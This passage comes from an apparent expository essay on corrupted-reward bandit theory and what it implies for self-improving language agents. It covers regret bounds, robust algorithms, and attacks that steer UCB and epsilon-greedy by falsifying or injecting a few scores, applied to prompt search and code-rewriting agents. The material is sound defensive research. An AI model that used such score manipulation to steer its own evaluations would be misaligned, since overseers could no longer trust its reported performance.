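# What regret bounds under corrupted rewards imply for self-improving language agents

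## Bandits, regret and corrupted rewards, and how a self-improving agent fits the model

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees the reward only of the option it chose. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the problem to medical trials, where doctors want to learn which treatment works better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements.

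Some theorists have added to the bandit model an adversary who alters part of the rewards before the learner sees them, and have worked out how much the learner must lose as a result. Their results may bear on self-improving language agents, which are programs built around a large language model that revise their own answers, instructions, weights or code and keep the revisions that score well. The scores come from unit tests, benchmarks or other models, and any of these can be wrong. Whether the theory is useful for such an agent depends on how closely its loop of trial and selection resembles a bandit problem.

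### Rounds, gaps and regret

The basic model has K options, called arms, and T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the learner chooses an arm, observes a reward between 0 and 1 for that arm, and updates its estimates before choosing again. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, and each pull of the arm draws independently from it.

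Write μ(a) for the true average reward of arm a, and μ* for that of the best arm. The gap of arm a is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), the amount the learner loses on average each time it picks a. Regret adds up these losses over the arms a₁, a₂, … that the learner actually chose:

R(T) = T·μ* − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

Equivalently, regret is the sum over inferior arms of each arm's gap times its number of pulls. Because the gaps are differences in average reward, a lucky draw from a bad arm does not reduce regret.

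Theorists mostly care about how regret grows with T. Linear growth means that the learner keeps losing the same amount per round, as it would if it had settled on the wrong arm. With square-root growth, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes four times as many rounds. When T goes from a thousand to a million, linear regret rises a thousandfold, square-root regret rises about 32-fold, and logarithmic regret only doubles.

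Slivkins proves that for every bandit algorithm there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least of order √(KT). In the hard problems, one arm is better than the rest by about √(K/T). Telling two arms apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls, where Δ is the gap between their mean rewards, so a gap this small can't be detected reliably in time, yet the loss from choosing worse arms still adds up to order √(KT) over T rounds. Logarithmic regret bounds are consistent with this result because they contain a factor of 1/Δ, which grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

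### Exploration and three standard algorithms

Exploration means trying an arm that currently looks inferior in order to learn more about it. A learner that never explores can get stuck on a worse arm. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and another does so on 60%, with a reward of 0 otherwise. The learner tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher average. With probability 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, the better arm gives 0 on its only trial and the worse arm gives 1. The worse arm's average then always stays above the better arm's average of 0, so the learner never tries the better arm again. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the failure of this greedy strategy to motivate deliberate exploration. The simplest remedy is to try every arm a set number of times and then commit to the one with the highest average, which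 brings regret down to order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

Epsilon-greedy spreads exploration over time by picking a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise picking the arm with the best average so far. If ε stays constant, regret is linear because the random picks never stop. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes a schedule that shrinks ε over time and achieves logarithmic regret, but setting it requires knowing a lower bound on the smallest gap. Slivkins gives a schedule that doesn't need this bound, in which ε falls roughly as t^(−1/3) and regret is again of order T^(2/3).

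UCB, short for upper confidence bound, uses the rewards it has seen to decide how to explore. For each arm it computes the average reward so far plus a confidence radius, √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest sum. An arm can have the highest sum because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely tried it, and both are good reasons to pull it. With high probability, every average lies within its confidence radius of the arm's true mean. In that case, if UCB pulls an inferior arm, that arm's sum is at least μ*, the best arm's mean, and at most its own mean μ(a) plus two radii. The gap Δ between the two means is therefore at most two radii, which limits the arm to about 8 ln T / Δ² pulls. Multiplying by the gap bounds the regret from each inferior arm at about 8 ln T / Δ. The same argument gives a bound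 of order √(KT ln T) that holds for any gaps and is close to the best possible.

Arm elimination uses the same radii to decide which arms to drop. The learner pulls all remaining arms in turn, and drops an arm as soon as its average plus radius falls below some other arm's average minus radius. The regret bounds match those of UCB up to constants. The learner never pulls a dropped arm again. This is almost harmless when rewards are uncorrupted, since the best arm survives with high probability, but corrupted rewards can make the learner drop the best arm permanently.

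### Corrupted rewards

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. One motivating case was click fraud, in which bots search for an advertisement and don't click on it, so that a competitor's looks better. In each round, the environment draws a true reward for every arm. The model then adds a step in which an adversary, who sees these draws and the whole history, may replace any of them with another number between 0 and 1. The adversary knows the probability that the learner will pick each arm, but not which arm it will pick. The learner then picks an arm and sees the observed reward, which may differ from the true one.

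The corruption budget C is the total size of these changes. In each round one takes the largest change made to any arm, and C is the sum over all rounds:

C = Σₜ maxₐ |observed rewardₜ(a) − true rewardₜ(a)|

Turning a failed test into a pass uses up 1 unit, and raising a grade from 0.6 to 0.8 uses up 0.2. (This is the weak corruption measure, which counts changes to arms the learner did not pick; the strong measure counts only the change to the arm it did pick.)

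A second model of corruption fixes how often it happens but does not limit its size. In *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022), each reward has a fixed probability η, called the contamination fraction and below one half, of coming from an arbitrary other distribution. *CRIMED* (2023) uses the same setting and distinguishes it from both the budget model and the older adversarial bandit, in which rewards have no true underlying distribution.

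If scores lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction η of them are false, the total corruption C over T rounds is at most about ηT, because each falsification changes a score by at most 1. If the average falsification has size s, C is about sηT. Either way, C doubles when T doubles. A guarantee of the form "ordinary regret plus C" is therefore reassuring if an attacker can change scores by at most 100 in total, however long the run lasts. But if 5% of all scores are false, the guarantee grows linearly in T, and the corruption term per round does not shrink in a longer run. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) derive a bound of this form for corruption at a fixed rate. It is ηT plus the usual sum of 1/Δ terms, up to logarithmic factors.

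### Regret on true and on observed rewards

When true and observed rewards differ, regret can be measured on either. Lykouris and colleagues use the observed rewards, which treats a fraudulent click as if it paid real money. Gupta and colleagues use the true rewards, and argue that this is what people want in the motivating cases, since nobody values fake clicks. True rewards are also the better measure for an agent, because a prompt that gets credit for tasks it failed has not solved more tasks.

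The two quantities cannot drift arbitrarily far apart. Compare the learner with one particular arm. In a given round its shortfall is that arm's reward minus the reward of the arm it chose. If the adversary changes each of these by at most c, the difference between them moves by at most 2c. Adding up the rounds, the shortfall moves by at most 2C, and since this is true for every comparison arm, it is true for the best one. (The argument compares totals of actual draws. Regret defined through averages also differs from these totals by chance, and Gupta and colleagues show that their bounds survive the conversion with an extra logarithmic factor.)

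So if a bound contains a term proportional to C, it hardly matters whether it limits observed or true regret. For other bounds it matters a lot. Suppose two arms have true rewards that are always 0 and always 1, and an adversary swaps them in a random half of the rounds. The observed rewards of both arms now look like fair coin flips. A learner that guesses has observed regret of only about √T, because neither arm's observed total is much higher than its own. Its true regret is about T/2. Exp3, an algorithm designed for rewards chosen by an adversary, guarantees observed regret of order √T at any level of corruption, but in this example that guarantee allows true regret of about T/2.

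### Four agent loops as bandit problems

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of self-improvement as three operations. The system generates a candidate change to itself, obtains feedback on the candidate, and decides whether to retain it. The resulting system starts the next round. The bandit model applies to the choice the system makes based on feedback.

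Research on such loops has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 preprints from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 393 concern systems that improve during use by revising answers, adapting weights or changing their own prompts, skills and code. Another 340 concern models that train on data or rewards they produce themselves, and 318 concern the judges and verifiers that supply the scores. The remaining 199 cover automated research, theory and safety. About 74% of the papers date from 2026, but that share probably overstates the growth because the collection is a sample and the search favoured recent work. Paper counts are also at best indirect evidence of how many deployed systems run these loops. Chen, Wang and Qu judge that in nearly all of the papers the system improves against a fixed external evaluator, as the bandit model assumes.

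| Loop | Arm | One round | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refining an answer | A draft, or a way of revising | Write and score a draft | Score from a judge or test | Whether the answer is right |
| Searching over prompts | A candidate prompt | Run the prompt on a task | Score on that task | Success rate on the intended tasks |
| Training weights | A solution strategy | Sample and score a solution | Verdict of a verifier or judge | Whether the solution is sound |
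| Rewriting code | A code change, or the agent version it produces | Run the new version on a test task | Benchmark result | Usefulness on real work |

In answer refinement, the model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it without changing its weights. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, established the pattern. The bandit model fits only loosely, because a bandit learner pulls each arm many times and averages the rewards, whereas an agent often scores a draft just once and has no other scores to average with a false one. The fit improves if the arm is a revision strategy that the agent applies to many questions. The damage from a false score stays small, however, because, as Chen and colleagues observe, any gains from refinement disappear when the episode ends.

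Prompt search is much closer to the textbook bandit problem. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists prompt selection among the decisions that bandit algorithms can take over, and corrupted feedback among the kinds a bandit may receive. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) applies the theory directly by dividing a fixed evaluation budget into rounds and dropping prompts after each round until one is left. Other optimisers add new arms during the search. GEPA, for example, reads records of past runs, proposes revised instructions and evaluates them before keeping any.

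Someone tuning a prompt usually cares much more about the final prompt than about the runs wasted finding it. Cumulative regret is still relevant to that final choice. If the agent picks one of its T rounds at random and returns the arm it played in that round, the expected gap of the returned arm is the expected regret divided by T. Slivkins points out that algorithms designed only for the final choice can do much better than this.

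Weight training changes the model itself. Usually the model samples many solutions, a verifier or judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In SEAL, the model also writes its own training material and trains on it, and its performance afterwards is the reward for writing that material. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that methods like these, and those that edit prompts or code, depend on feedback that is easy to get, such as answer checks and benchmark scores. A bandit learner pulls one arm at a time and keeps a separate estimate for each, whereas a training step shifts the probability of many strategies together, including some that were never sampled. A false reward for one arm can therefore change how likely the model is to choose others.

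The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known agent that rewrites its own code. It takes an earlier version of itself from an archive, edits that version's program, runs the result on coding benchmarks and stores evaluated versions as possible parents for later ones. The number of arms therefore grows with the number of rounds, while the bounds above assume a fixed K. A later system, Hyperagents, can also modify the component that proposes the modifications. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) remark in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that changes to the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around a model, are generally easier to reverse than changes to its weights. That helps only if somebody notices that a change was bad. Until then the agent builds on it, so a false score affects which candidates exist later, whereas in the basic bandit model the set of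 arms doesn't depend on the rewards.

### A running example: ten prompts and 2,000 runs

Suppose an agent has 10 candidate prompts and a budget of 2,000 scored runs, each of which passes or fails. One prompt has a true pass rate 0.1 higher than each of the others, say 70% against 60%. The recorded score is wrong in 100 of the runs, or 5%.

A false score changes a run's reward by at most 1, so C is at most 100. The worst possible regret is 2,000 × 0.1 = 200, reached only if the agent never runs the best prompt. Dividing the runs equally among the prompts would give a regret of 180, so an agent that has learned nothing does almost as badly as one that has been completely misled. If C is 100, a bound of "a constant times C" is uninformative once the constant reaches 2, because regret cannot exceed 200 anyway. True and observed regret can also differ by up to 2C, which is then as large as the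 worst possible regret.

The problem is already hard with uncorrupted scores. √(KT) is about 141, and the gap of 0.1 is not far above √(K/T), about 0.07, which is the gap in the hardest problems. The UCB bound on runs of each inferior prompt is roughly 6,080, three times the total budget. After 200 runs per prompt the confidence radius is still about 0.28, so arm elimination with these textbook constants would most likely not have eliminated any prompts. Simply comparing pass rates works better, since the standard error of the difference between two prompts is then about 0.05, half the gap. But one of the nine inferior prompts may well score higher than the best one by luck.

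When every prompt gets the same number of runs, the harm the 100 false scores can do depends on where they fall. If they are spread evenly, each prompt gets 10, which change its measured pass rate by at most 5 percentage points. If all 100 fall on the best prompt, they can lower its measured rate from 70% to 20%.

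## Attacks that steer standard bandit algorithms by changing few rewards

In the running example, the harm from 100 false scores depends on where they fall, and an attacker who can watch the learner can choose where to put each one. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) worked out how little such an attacker needs to change to control epsilon-greedy and UCB, in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*.

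Their attacker sits between the environment and the learner. In each round the learner chooses an arm and the environment draws a true reward. The attacker sees both, subtracts an amount α (often zero) from the reward, and passes the result to the learner, who doesn't know about the interference. The attacker has picked one inferior arm as the target, and succeeds if the learner chooses it in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The attack is measured by the total size of these changes, which is the strong corruption measure.

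In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary has to fix its changes before the learner picks an arm. This restriction hardly limits an attack on UCB, because past rewards determine UCB's next choice and the adversary can compute it in advance. It matters more against a randomised algorithm, since an attacker who sees the choice first never wastes a change on an arm the learner skips.

### Dragging rivals down or pushing the target up

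Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's true mean. Whenever the learner chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to bring that arm's mean slightly below the target's. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm. A learner with logarithmic regret abandons bad arms quickly, trying each one only about log T times, so the attacker has to alter only about log T rewards per arm.

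Raising the target's rewards would mislead the learner just as well, but the attacker would have to change the reward every time the learner chose the target, which is nearly every round. The total change to the rewards would therefore grow in proportion to T.

Suppose two prompts pass 70% and 60% of the time, and an attacker wants UCB to use the worse one for almost all of a million runs. The attacker can make the better prompt look like a 50% prompt by turning passes into failures on an average of 20% of its runs. With a gap of Δ = 0.1 over T = 1,000,000 runs, UCB uses the prompt that now looks worse at most about 8 ln T / Δ² ≈ 11,000 times, so the attacker changes at most about 2,200 results. Making the 60% prompt look like an 80% prompt instead would mean changing an average of 20% of the results on at least 989,000 runs, or about 198,000.

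### Attacks that work without knowing the means

A real attacker doesn't know the true means. Subtracting the same constant from every rival's rewards works only if the constant exceeds the largest lead that any rival has over the target. In a simulation with a lead of 1, a constant of 1.2 succeeded and one of 0.8 failed. Jun and colleagues instead let the attacker estimate the means from the rewards so far and add a safety margin based on

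β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · ln(π²KN² / 3δ) )

Here N is the number of times the learner has pulled an arm, and σ describes how noisy the rewards are (0.5 is enough for any reward between 0 and 1). With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of each arm's true rewards stays within β of that arm's mean throughout the run.

Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker lowers a rival arm's reward just enough to keep that arm's observed average at least 2β below the target's. The margin is 2β because the target's average may be too high by β now and too low by β later. The target therefore stays ahead, and epsilon-greedy picks other arms only when it explores. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, this happens about log T times, and the attacker changes rewards by a total of about log T times the sum of the rivals' leads over the target, plus a smaller term of order √log T.

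UCB needs a further margin, Δ₀, because an arm with few pulls gets a large confidence radius. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the radius is 3σ√(ln t / n) after n pulls. UCB can return to a rival only while this radius is larger than Δ₀, so n can't go much beyond 9σ² ln t / Δ₀². With probability at least 1 − δ, UCB therefore chooses the target in at least

T − (K − 1) · (2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) · ln T)

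rounds. With Δ₀ of about the same size as σ, the cost of the attack is again of order log T.

In simulations with two arms whose means differed by 0.1, with σ also 0.1, epsilon-greedy chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without it. UCB chose the worse arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without it. The attacker doesn't alter the reward from the first pull of each arm, so a single altered reward kept UCB away from the better arm for the rest of the run. Plots of the total change to the rewards all rise sharply near the start and slowly afterwards.

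A larger Δ₀ means bigger changes but fewer of them. If the attacker knows T in advance, setting Δ₀ to about σ√(log T) reduces the total change to the rewards to order Kσ√(log T), which for long runs is less than the oracle attack requires. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T can do as well. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) showed that the attacker can, by making the margin 10% larger each time UCB pulls the same rival. UCB then pulls each rival about log log T times. Zuo's formula gives at most 11 pulls per rival in 2,000 rounds and 15 in 10 million.

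Zuo also proved that any successful attack on UCB must change rewards by a total of at least order √log T. For epsilon-greedy the minimum is of order log T, because the algorithm keeps returning to the better arm at random and the attacker has to keep altering that arm's rewards. Zuo concluded that UCB may be the easiest of the standard algorithms to exploit. A later version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), adds matching bounds for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm at random and picks the arm with the highest draw.

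### The running example, and what a 0-to-1 scale changes

In the running example, K is 10 and T is 2,000. Suppose σ and Δ₀ are both 0.5 and the target is one of the nine inferior prompts. UCB then runs each of the other nine prompts at most 2 + 9 × 7.6, or about 70, times, and runs the target at least about 1,366 times out of 2,000. The best prompt is among those nine, so regret is at least 193, compared with 180 if the runs were divided equally among all ten prompts.

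The theorem's guarantee about the total change to the rewards is much weaker. With δ at 5%, it limits that change to about 1,150, more than eleven times the 100 available in the example. The limit is probably loose, but logarithmic growth clearly doesn't guarantee that the total change will be small in a run this short.

The attack also assumes that the attacker can report any number as a reward. If the target has had only one run when UCB returns to a rival, the rule requires pushing that rival's observed average to −3.1 or lower. A pass/fail score can't go that low, and a system that clips scores to between 0 and 1 would undo most of the change. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded rewards need a separate analysis.

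*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which the attacker reports 0 whenever the learner chooses anything but the target. This steers any learner with logarithmic regret, and the expected total change to the rewards is of order (K − 1) log T / μ², where μ is the target's true mean. The paper also proves that when scores lie between 0 and 1, any successful attack on UCB needs a total change of at least order log T. In a long enough run, UCB pulls every arm at least ln(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it sees, so one early change can't permanently stop it from choosing an arm. Clipping therefore raises the minimum total change needed to attack UCB from order √log T to order log T, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

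By a rough calculation for the running example, the UCB rule from the previous section would run each rival prompt about 32 times and the target about 1,700 times. The attacker would have to record about 170 passes as failures. An attacker limited to 100 false scores would use them up after about 320 runs, and the honest scores from the remaining 1,680 would dilute the false ones. UCB explores so much over 2,000 runs that it is fairly hard to steer.

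Attackers can also steer algorithms designed for adversarial rewards. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), Ma and Zhou prove that an attacker can steer any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T, using a total change to the rewards that also grows more slowly than T. Exp3 is vulnerable because its regret guarantee applies to the observed rewards, which the attacker controls. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, gives better defences against an attacker who sees the algorithm's choice before changing the reward, with regret bounds that depend on the attacker's budget.

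### Timing

Often an attacker can't alter genuine scores but can add fake ones, as with fake product reviews. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with fake scores inside the normal range. The attacker waits until UCB has a certain number of scores for an arm, then adds enough fake scores of the lowest possible value to pull the arm's average well below the target arm's. UCB counts the fakes as real pulls, so they also shrink the arm's confidence radius, which makes UCB even less likely to collect the genuine scores that would correct the average.

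They tested the attack on ten films, with pass/fail rewards based on real ratings, and made the least popular film the target. UCB chose it in 99.68% of a million rounds, but in only 0.02% when they added the same fake scores at random times. Probably most of the randomly timed scores arrived after the better films had collected so many genuine ratings that a few bad ones made no difference.

The attacker can also act before the run begins if the learner starts from a log of earlier results. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) shows that fake records in the log can make UCB choose the target in every later round with high probability, even though all later scores are genuine. If the target's mean is well above the minimum score, this takes on the order of K log T fake records. If the target's mean is close to the minimum, the attacker can't push the rivals far enough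 below it. The smallest successful attack then needs about T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3) fake records, about two-thirds of which promote the target. Lowering the rivals' scores is therefore better than raising the target's only when the target's mean is far enough above the minimum.

### Transformers that learn bandit tasks from their history

UCB and epsilon-greedy are fixed formulas, whereas a language-model agent decides what to try next by reading a record of past attempts and their scores. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) tested an intermediate case, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on many bandit tasks to predict the best arm from a history of choices and rewards. Its weights stay fixed during a new task and only the history grows, so false rewards can mislead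 it only through that history.

Each task had five arms with true means drawn at random between 0 and 1, and lasted 500 rounds. In a set fraction of rounds, an attacker added an amount to the reward that depended on the chosen arm. To make the transformer robust, the researchers trained it on 200 tasks at once, together with a separate attacker for each task. In every training round, the transformer played all the tasks under attack. Each attacker then adjusted its changes to reduce the transformer's true reward further, within a soft limit on their size, and the transformer trained to identify the arm with the highest true mean from the corrupted history.

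The researchers compared it with Thompson sampling, UCB and a robust version of each. Robust UCB ignores the highest and lowest rewards of each arm, and robust Thompson sampling explores more to allow for corruption. The table gives average true regret when the attacker had trained against ordinary Thompson sampling. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Learner | No attack | 10% of rewards attacked | 20% | 40% |
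|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained with attackers | 13.8 | 14.2 | 19.4 | 29.8 |
| Transformer trained without attackers | 12.1 | 21.9 | 35.1 | 61.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 27.4 | 51.8 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.5 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 90.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 29.2 | 49.4 | 87.8 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 19.6 | 34.4 | 79.9 |

(The no-attack column uses the versions prepared for 40% corruption.)

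When 10% of rewards are attacked, Thompson sampling's regret triples, while the adversarially trained transformer's hardly changes. Robust Thompson sampling did worse than the ordinary kind with the settings its designers recommend, and barely better after Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned it. They did not test the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, so the table doesn't show how a learned defence compares with the methods that have the strongest guarantees.

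Sasnauskas and colleagues attribute part of the transformer's advantage to its having learned which rewards are plausible in these tasks. Under their limit, the attackers in the table could shift a single arm's rewards by about 3. True means never exceed 1, so such rewards are easy to recognise as implausible. With a limit of 1 and 40% of rewards attacked, the advantage almost vanished. Regret was 29.3 for the adversarially trained transformer and 30.1 for Thompson sampling, each facing an attacker trained against it.

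How well the defence works also depends on the kind of attack. Against attackers that adapt to the history of the run, regret at 40% rose from 22.8 to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced it to 37.1, but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. The training also requires knowing the truly best arm in every practice task, which the developer of a self-improving agent often doesn't know.

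### Agents that rarely revisit rejected options

For agents, these results predict that a few early false scores can steer an optimiser that rarely revisits rejected options. UCB and epsilon-greedy keep returning to every arm, so an attacker has to keep falsifying scores, at least when scores stay between 0 and 1. If an optimiser discards candidates permanently, the attacker doesn't need to keep falsifying their scores.

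Suppose an agent runs each of the ten prompts 20 times and discards the five with the lowest scores. The best prompt passes about 14 of its 20 runs and the others about 12. If an attacker records five of the best prompt's passes as failures, it is left with about 9, and the agent will most likely discard it permanently. By comparison, an attacker needs about 170 false scores to control UCB for the whole run.

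In this setting, an attacker can also promote a bad prompt by changing few rewards. Turning all of the prompt's roughly eight failures into passes gives it a perfect score in the first round of selection. The number of changes grows linearly only if the attacker has to falsify the result of every later use of the prompt, and an agent usually stops scoring a prompt once it has chosen it.

How often language models return to rejected options therefore matters. One reason for concern is that language models in *Semantic Bandits* (2026) explored less when the options had informative-looking labels, and did much worse when the labels were misleading. Candidate prompts and drafts are text, so a model may well judge them partly by how they read. *DORA Explorer* (2026) has a useful measure for such tests, the share of runs in which the agent never chooses the best arm in the second half. If the prediction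 is right, a few false scores at the start should raise that share sharply, and the same number later should raise it much less.

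## Algorithms whose loss grows only in step with the corruption

Arm elimination never returns to a dropped arm, so an adversary can ruin the whole run by corrupting on the order of log T rounds at the start. Lykouris and colleagues set out to repair the algorithm so that regret would rise gradually with the corruption budget C, even if the learner doesn't know C.

A learner that knows C needs only a simple change. After n pulls, corruption can have moved an arm's average by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to the confidence radius. With high probability, it then never drops the best arm. It drops an arm with gap Δ after about 36 ln(2KT/δ)/Δ² pulls, plus 6C/Δ to allow for corruption, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The drawback is that the learner makes these extra pulls even if nobody corrupts the rewards. With C = 100 and Δ = 0.1, there are 6,000 of them per inferior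 arm.

### Layers that see only part of the corruption

To avoid this cost, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of arm elimination. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary has to fix its changes before this draw, so each change reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C. The total corruption reaching the slow copy is therefore at most 1 on average, and at most ln(1/δ) + 3 with probability at least 1 − δ, however large C is. Slightly wider confidence radii can account for this much corruption.

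The fast copy learns quickly from clean rewards but may drop the best arm if the rewards are corrupted. The slow copy therefore overrules it. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy has kept.

When C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, called layers, and picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Each layer runs half as fast as the one before and receives half as much corruption. Layers with 2^ℓ above C are reliable, but the learner never finds out which they are. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too, which Lykouris and colleagues call a global elimination. The fastest reliable layer therefore eventually removes every bad arm from the faster, unreliable layers.

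Until then, the unreliable layers can go on playing a bad arm. The reliable layer runs in only about one round in C, and it divides its rounds among up to K arms. The faster layers may therefore play the bad arm about KC times as often as the reliable layer does before dropping it. This is why C multiplies the ordinary regret in the final bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

R(T) ≤ constant × Σₐ [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a)

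The sum runs over the inferior arms. If C is zero, the bound is only a logarithmic factor worse than UCB's. Lykouris and colleagues prove the bound for regret on observed rewards, and it carries over to regret on true rewards because the two regrets differ by at most a multiple of C. They also show that an arm's contribution depends only on the corruption of its own rewards and the best arm's, so false scores for other arms don't increase it.

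### What no algorithm can avoid

Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable if regret is measured in true rewards. An adversary can make the random swaps from the earlier two-arm example in only the first 2C rounds. The corruption then totals about C, and the learner loses about C in true reward.

This is less obvious for observed rewards, because Exp3 keeps observed regret at order √T whatever the adversary does. Lykouris and colleagues prove that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean rewards can't be equally robust. They show that between any two small powers of T there is a corruption level C at which, on some problem, such an algorithm has regret of order C with a probability that doesn't vanish as T grows.

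The proof starts with an uncorrupted problem in which arm 2 has a mean of 1/2 and arm 1 a mean of 1/2 − Δ. An algorithm with logarithmic regret pulls arm 1 only about log T / Δ² times in total. The proof then divides the rounds into stretches, each ending at three times the round number at which it began. There are on the order of log T stretches, so in at least one of them, running from round C to round 3C, the algorithm pulls arm 1 only a constant number of times on average.

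The adversary then chooses a problem in which arm 1 is the better arm, with a mean of 1/2 + Δ, and lowers its rewards to a mean of 1/2 − Δ for the first C rounds. During those rounds the algorithm receives the same kind of rewards as in the uncorrupted problem. Afterwards it can detect the change only by pulling arm 1, and it may well not do so often enough before round 3C. In that case it loses about 2ΔC between rounds C and 3C. Measured by observed rewards, it gained at most about ΔC in the first C rounds by preferring arm 2, so a loss of order C remains. The attack works because an algorithm with low regret on clean rewards must check rejected arms very rarely.

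### BARBAR

The race between layers loses far more than this minimum. Gupta and colleagues came much closer to it with BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". The algorithm works in epochs:

1. Set the estimated gap of every arm to 1.
2. Plan λ / (estimated gap)² pulls for each arm, where λ = 1,024 · ln((8K/δ) · log₂ T). The sum of the planned pulls is the length of the epoch.
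3. In each round of the epoch, pick an arm at random, with probability proportional to its planned pulls.
4. At the end of epoch m, divide each arm's total reward from this epoch by its planned pulls. From each of these averages, subtract a sixteenth of the arm's old gap estimate, and take the highest result as the benchmark. An arm's new estimated gap is the benchmark minus its average, or 2^(−m) if that is larger.
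5. Discard the rewards and return to step 2.

The arm that looks best always has an estimated gap of 2^(−m), so its planned pulls quadruple from one epoch to the next. An arm that looks bad still gets about λ pulls in every epoch, and if its rewards improve, its estimated gap shrinks and it gets more pulls.

Random selection limits what the adversary can do to a rarely pulled arm. Suppose the adversary uses Cₘ of its budget in an epoch of Nₘ rounds. An arm that gets a tenth of the pulls receives about a tenth of the corruption aimed at it, so its average moves by about Cₘ/Nₘ. The same holds for an arm that gets half the pulls. The proof allows for 2Cₘ/Nₘ, plus ordinary sampling error. UCB and plain elimination choose arms predictably, so the adversary can save its changes for the rounds in which they pull a rarely pulled arm.

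Discarding old rewards limits how long the damage lasts. Corruption in one epoch can affect later ones only through the estimated gaps, and in the proof its influence falls by a factor of eight with each epoch. With probability 1 − δ, regret on true rewards is at most a constant times

K·C + Σₐ (log T / Δ(a)) · log((K/δ) · log T)

Corruption now adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the problems that are hardest without corruption. On these, BARBAR keeps regret at about √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, as long as C is below about √(T/K), whereas the bound for the race is already K^1.5·√T when C is 1.

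### Where the factor K comes from

The adversary can still exploit the rule that sets the length of each epoch. Suppose the best arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. After a few epochs, BARBAR pulls the best arm almost every time. The adversary then uses its whole corruption budget to set the best arm's reward to 0 throughout one epoch, so C is about the length of that epoch. BARBAR doesn't use data from earlier epochs, so all arms then look equally good. In the next epoch it pulls each of the K arms about 4C times. K − 1 of them give no reward, so regret is of order KC.

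Gupta and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could avoid the factor K in general, but showed that a learner can avoid it if it knows C, or the smallest gap, or the best arm's mean. A learner can also avoid it if it knows that all the corruption comes at the start, even if it doesn't know when the corruption ends. It does this by restarting ordinary arm elimination from scratch each time the number of rounds doubles. This could apply to an agent whose developer has fixed a faulty test, since every restart after the fix uses only sound scores.

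Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, removed the factor without such knowledge. Their algorithm, BARBAT, fixes the epoch lengths in advance, so the adversary can't lengthen them. It pulls each arm that looks inferior about as often as the arm's estimated gap calls for, and gives all the remaining pulls to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. That arm may be bad, so BARBAT lowers the failure probability it allows from epoch to epoch. Regret on true rewards is then of order C plus the usual terms with two logarithmic factors. Hu and Chen present this as solving the open problem, although the SAMBA paper discussed below cites a bound of order C + Σₐ log² T / Δ(a) for CBARBAR, an algorithm from 2021.

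### Adjusting the probabilities after every round

Tsallis-INF and SAMBA do without epochs and change the probability of each arm after every round.

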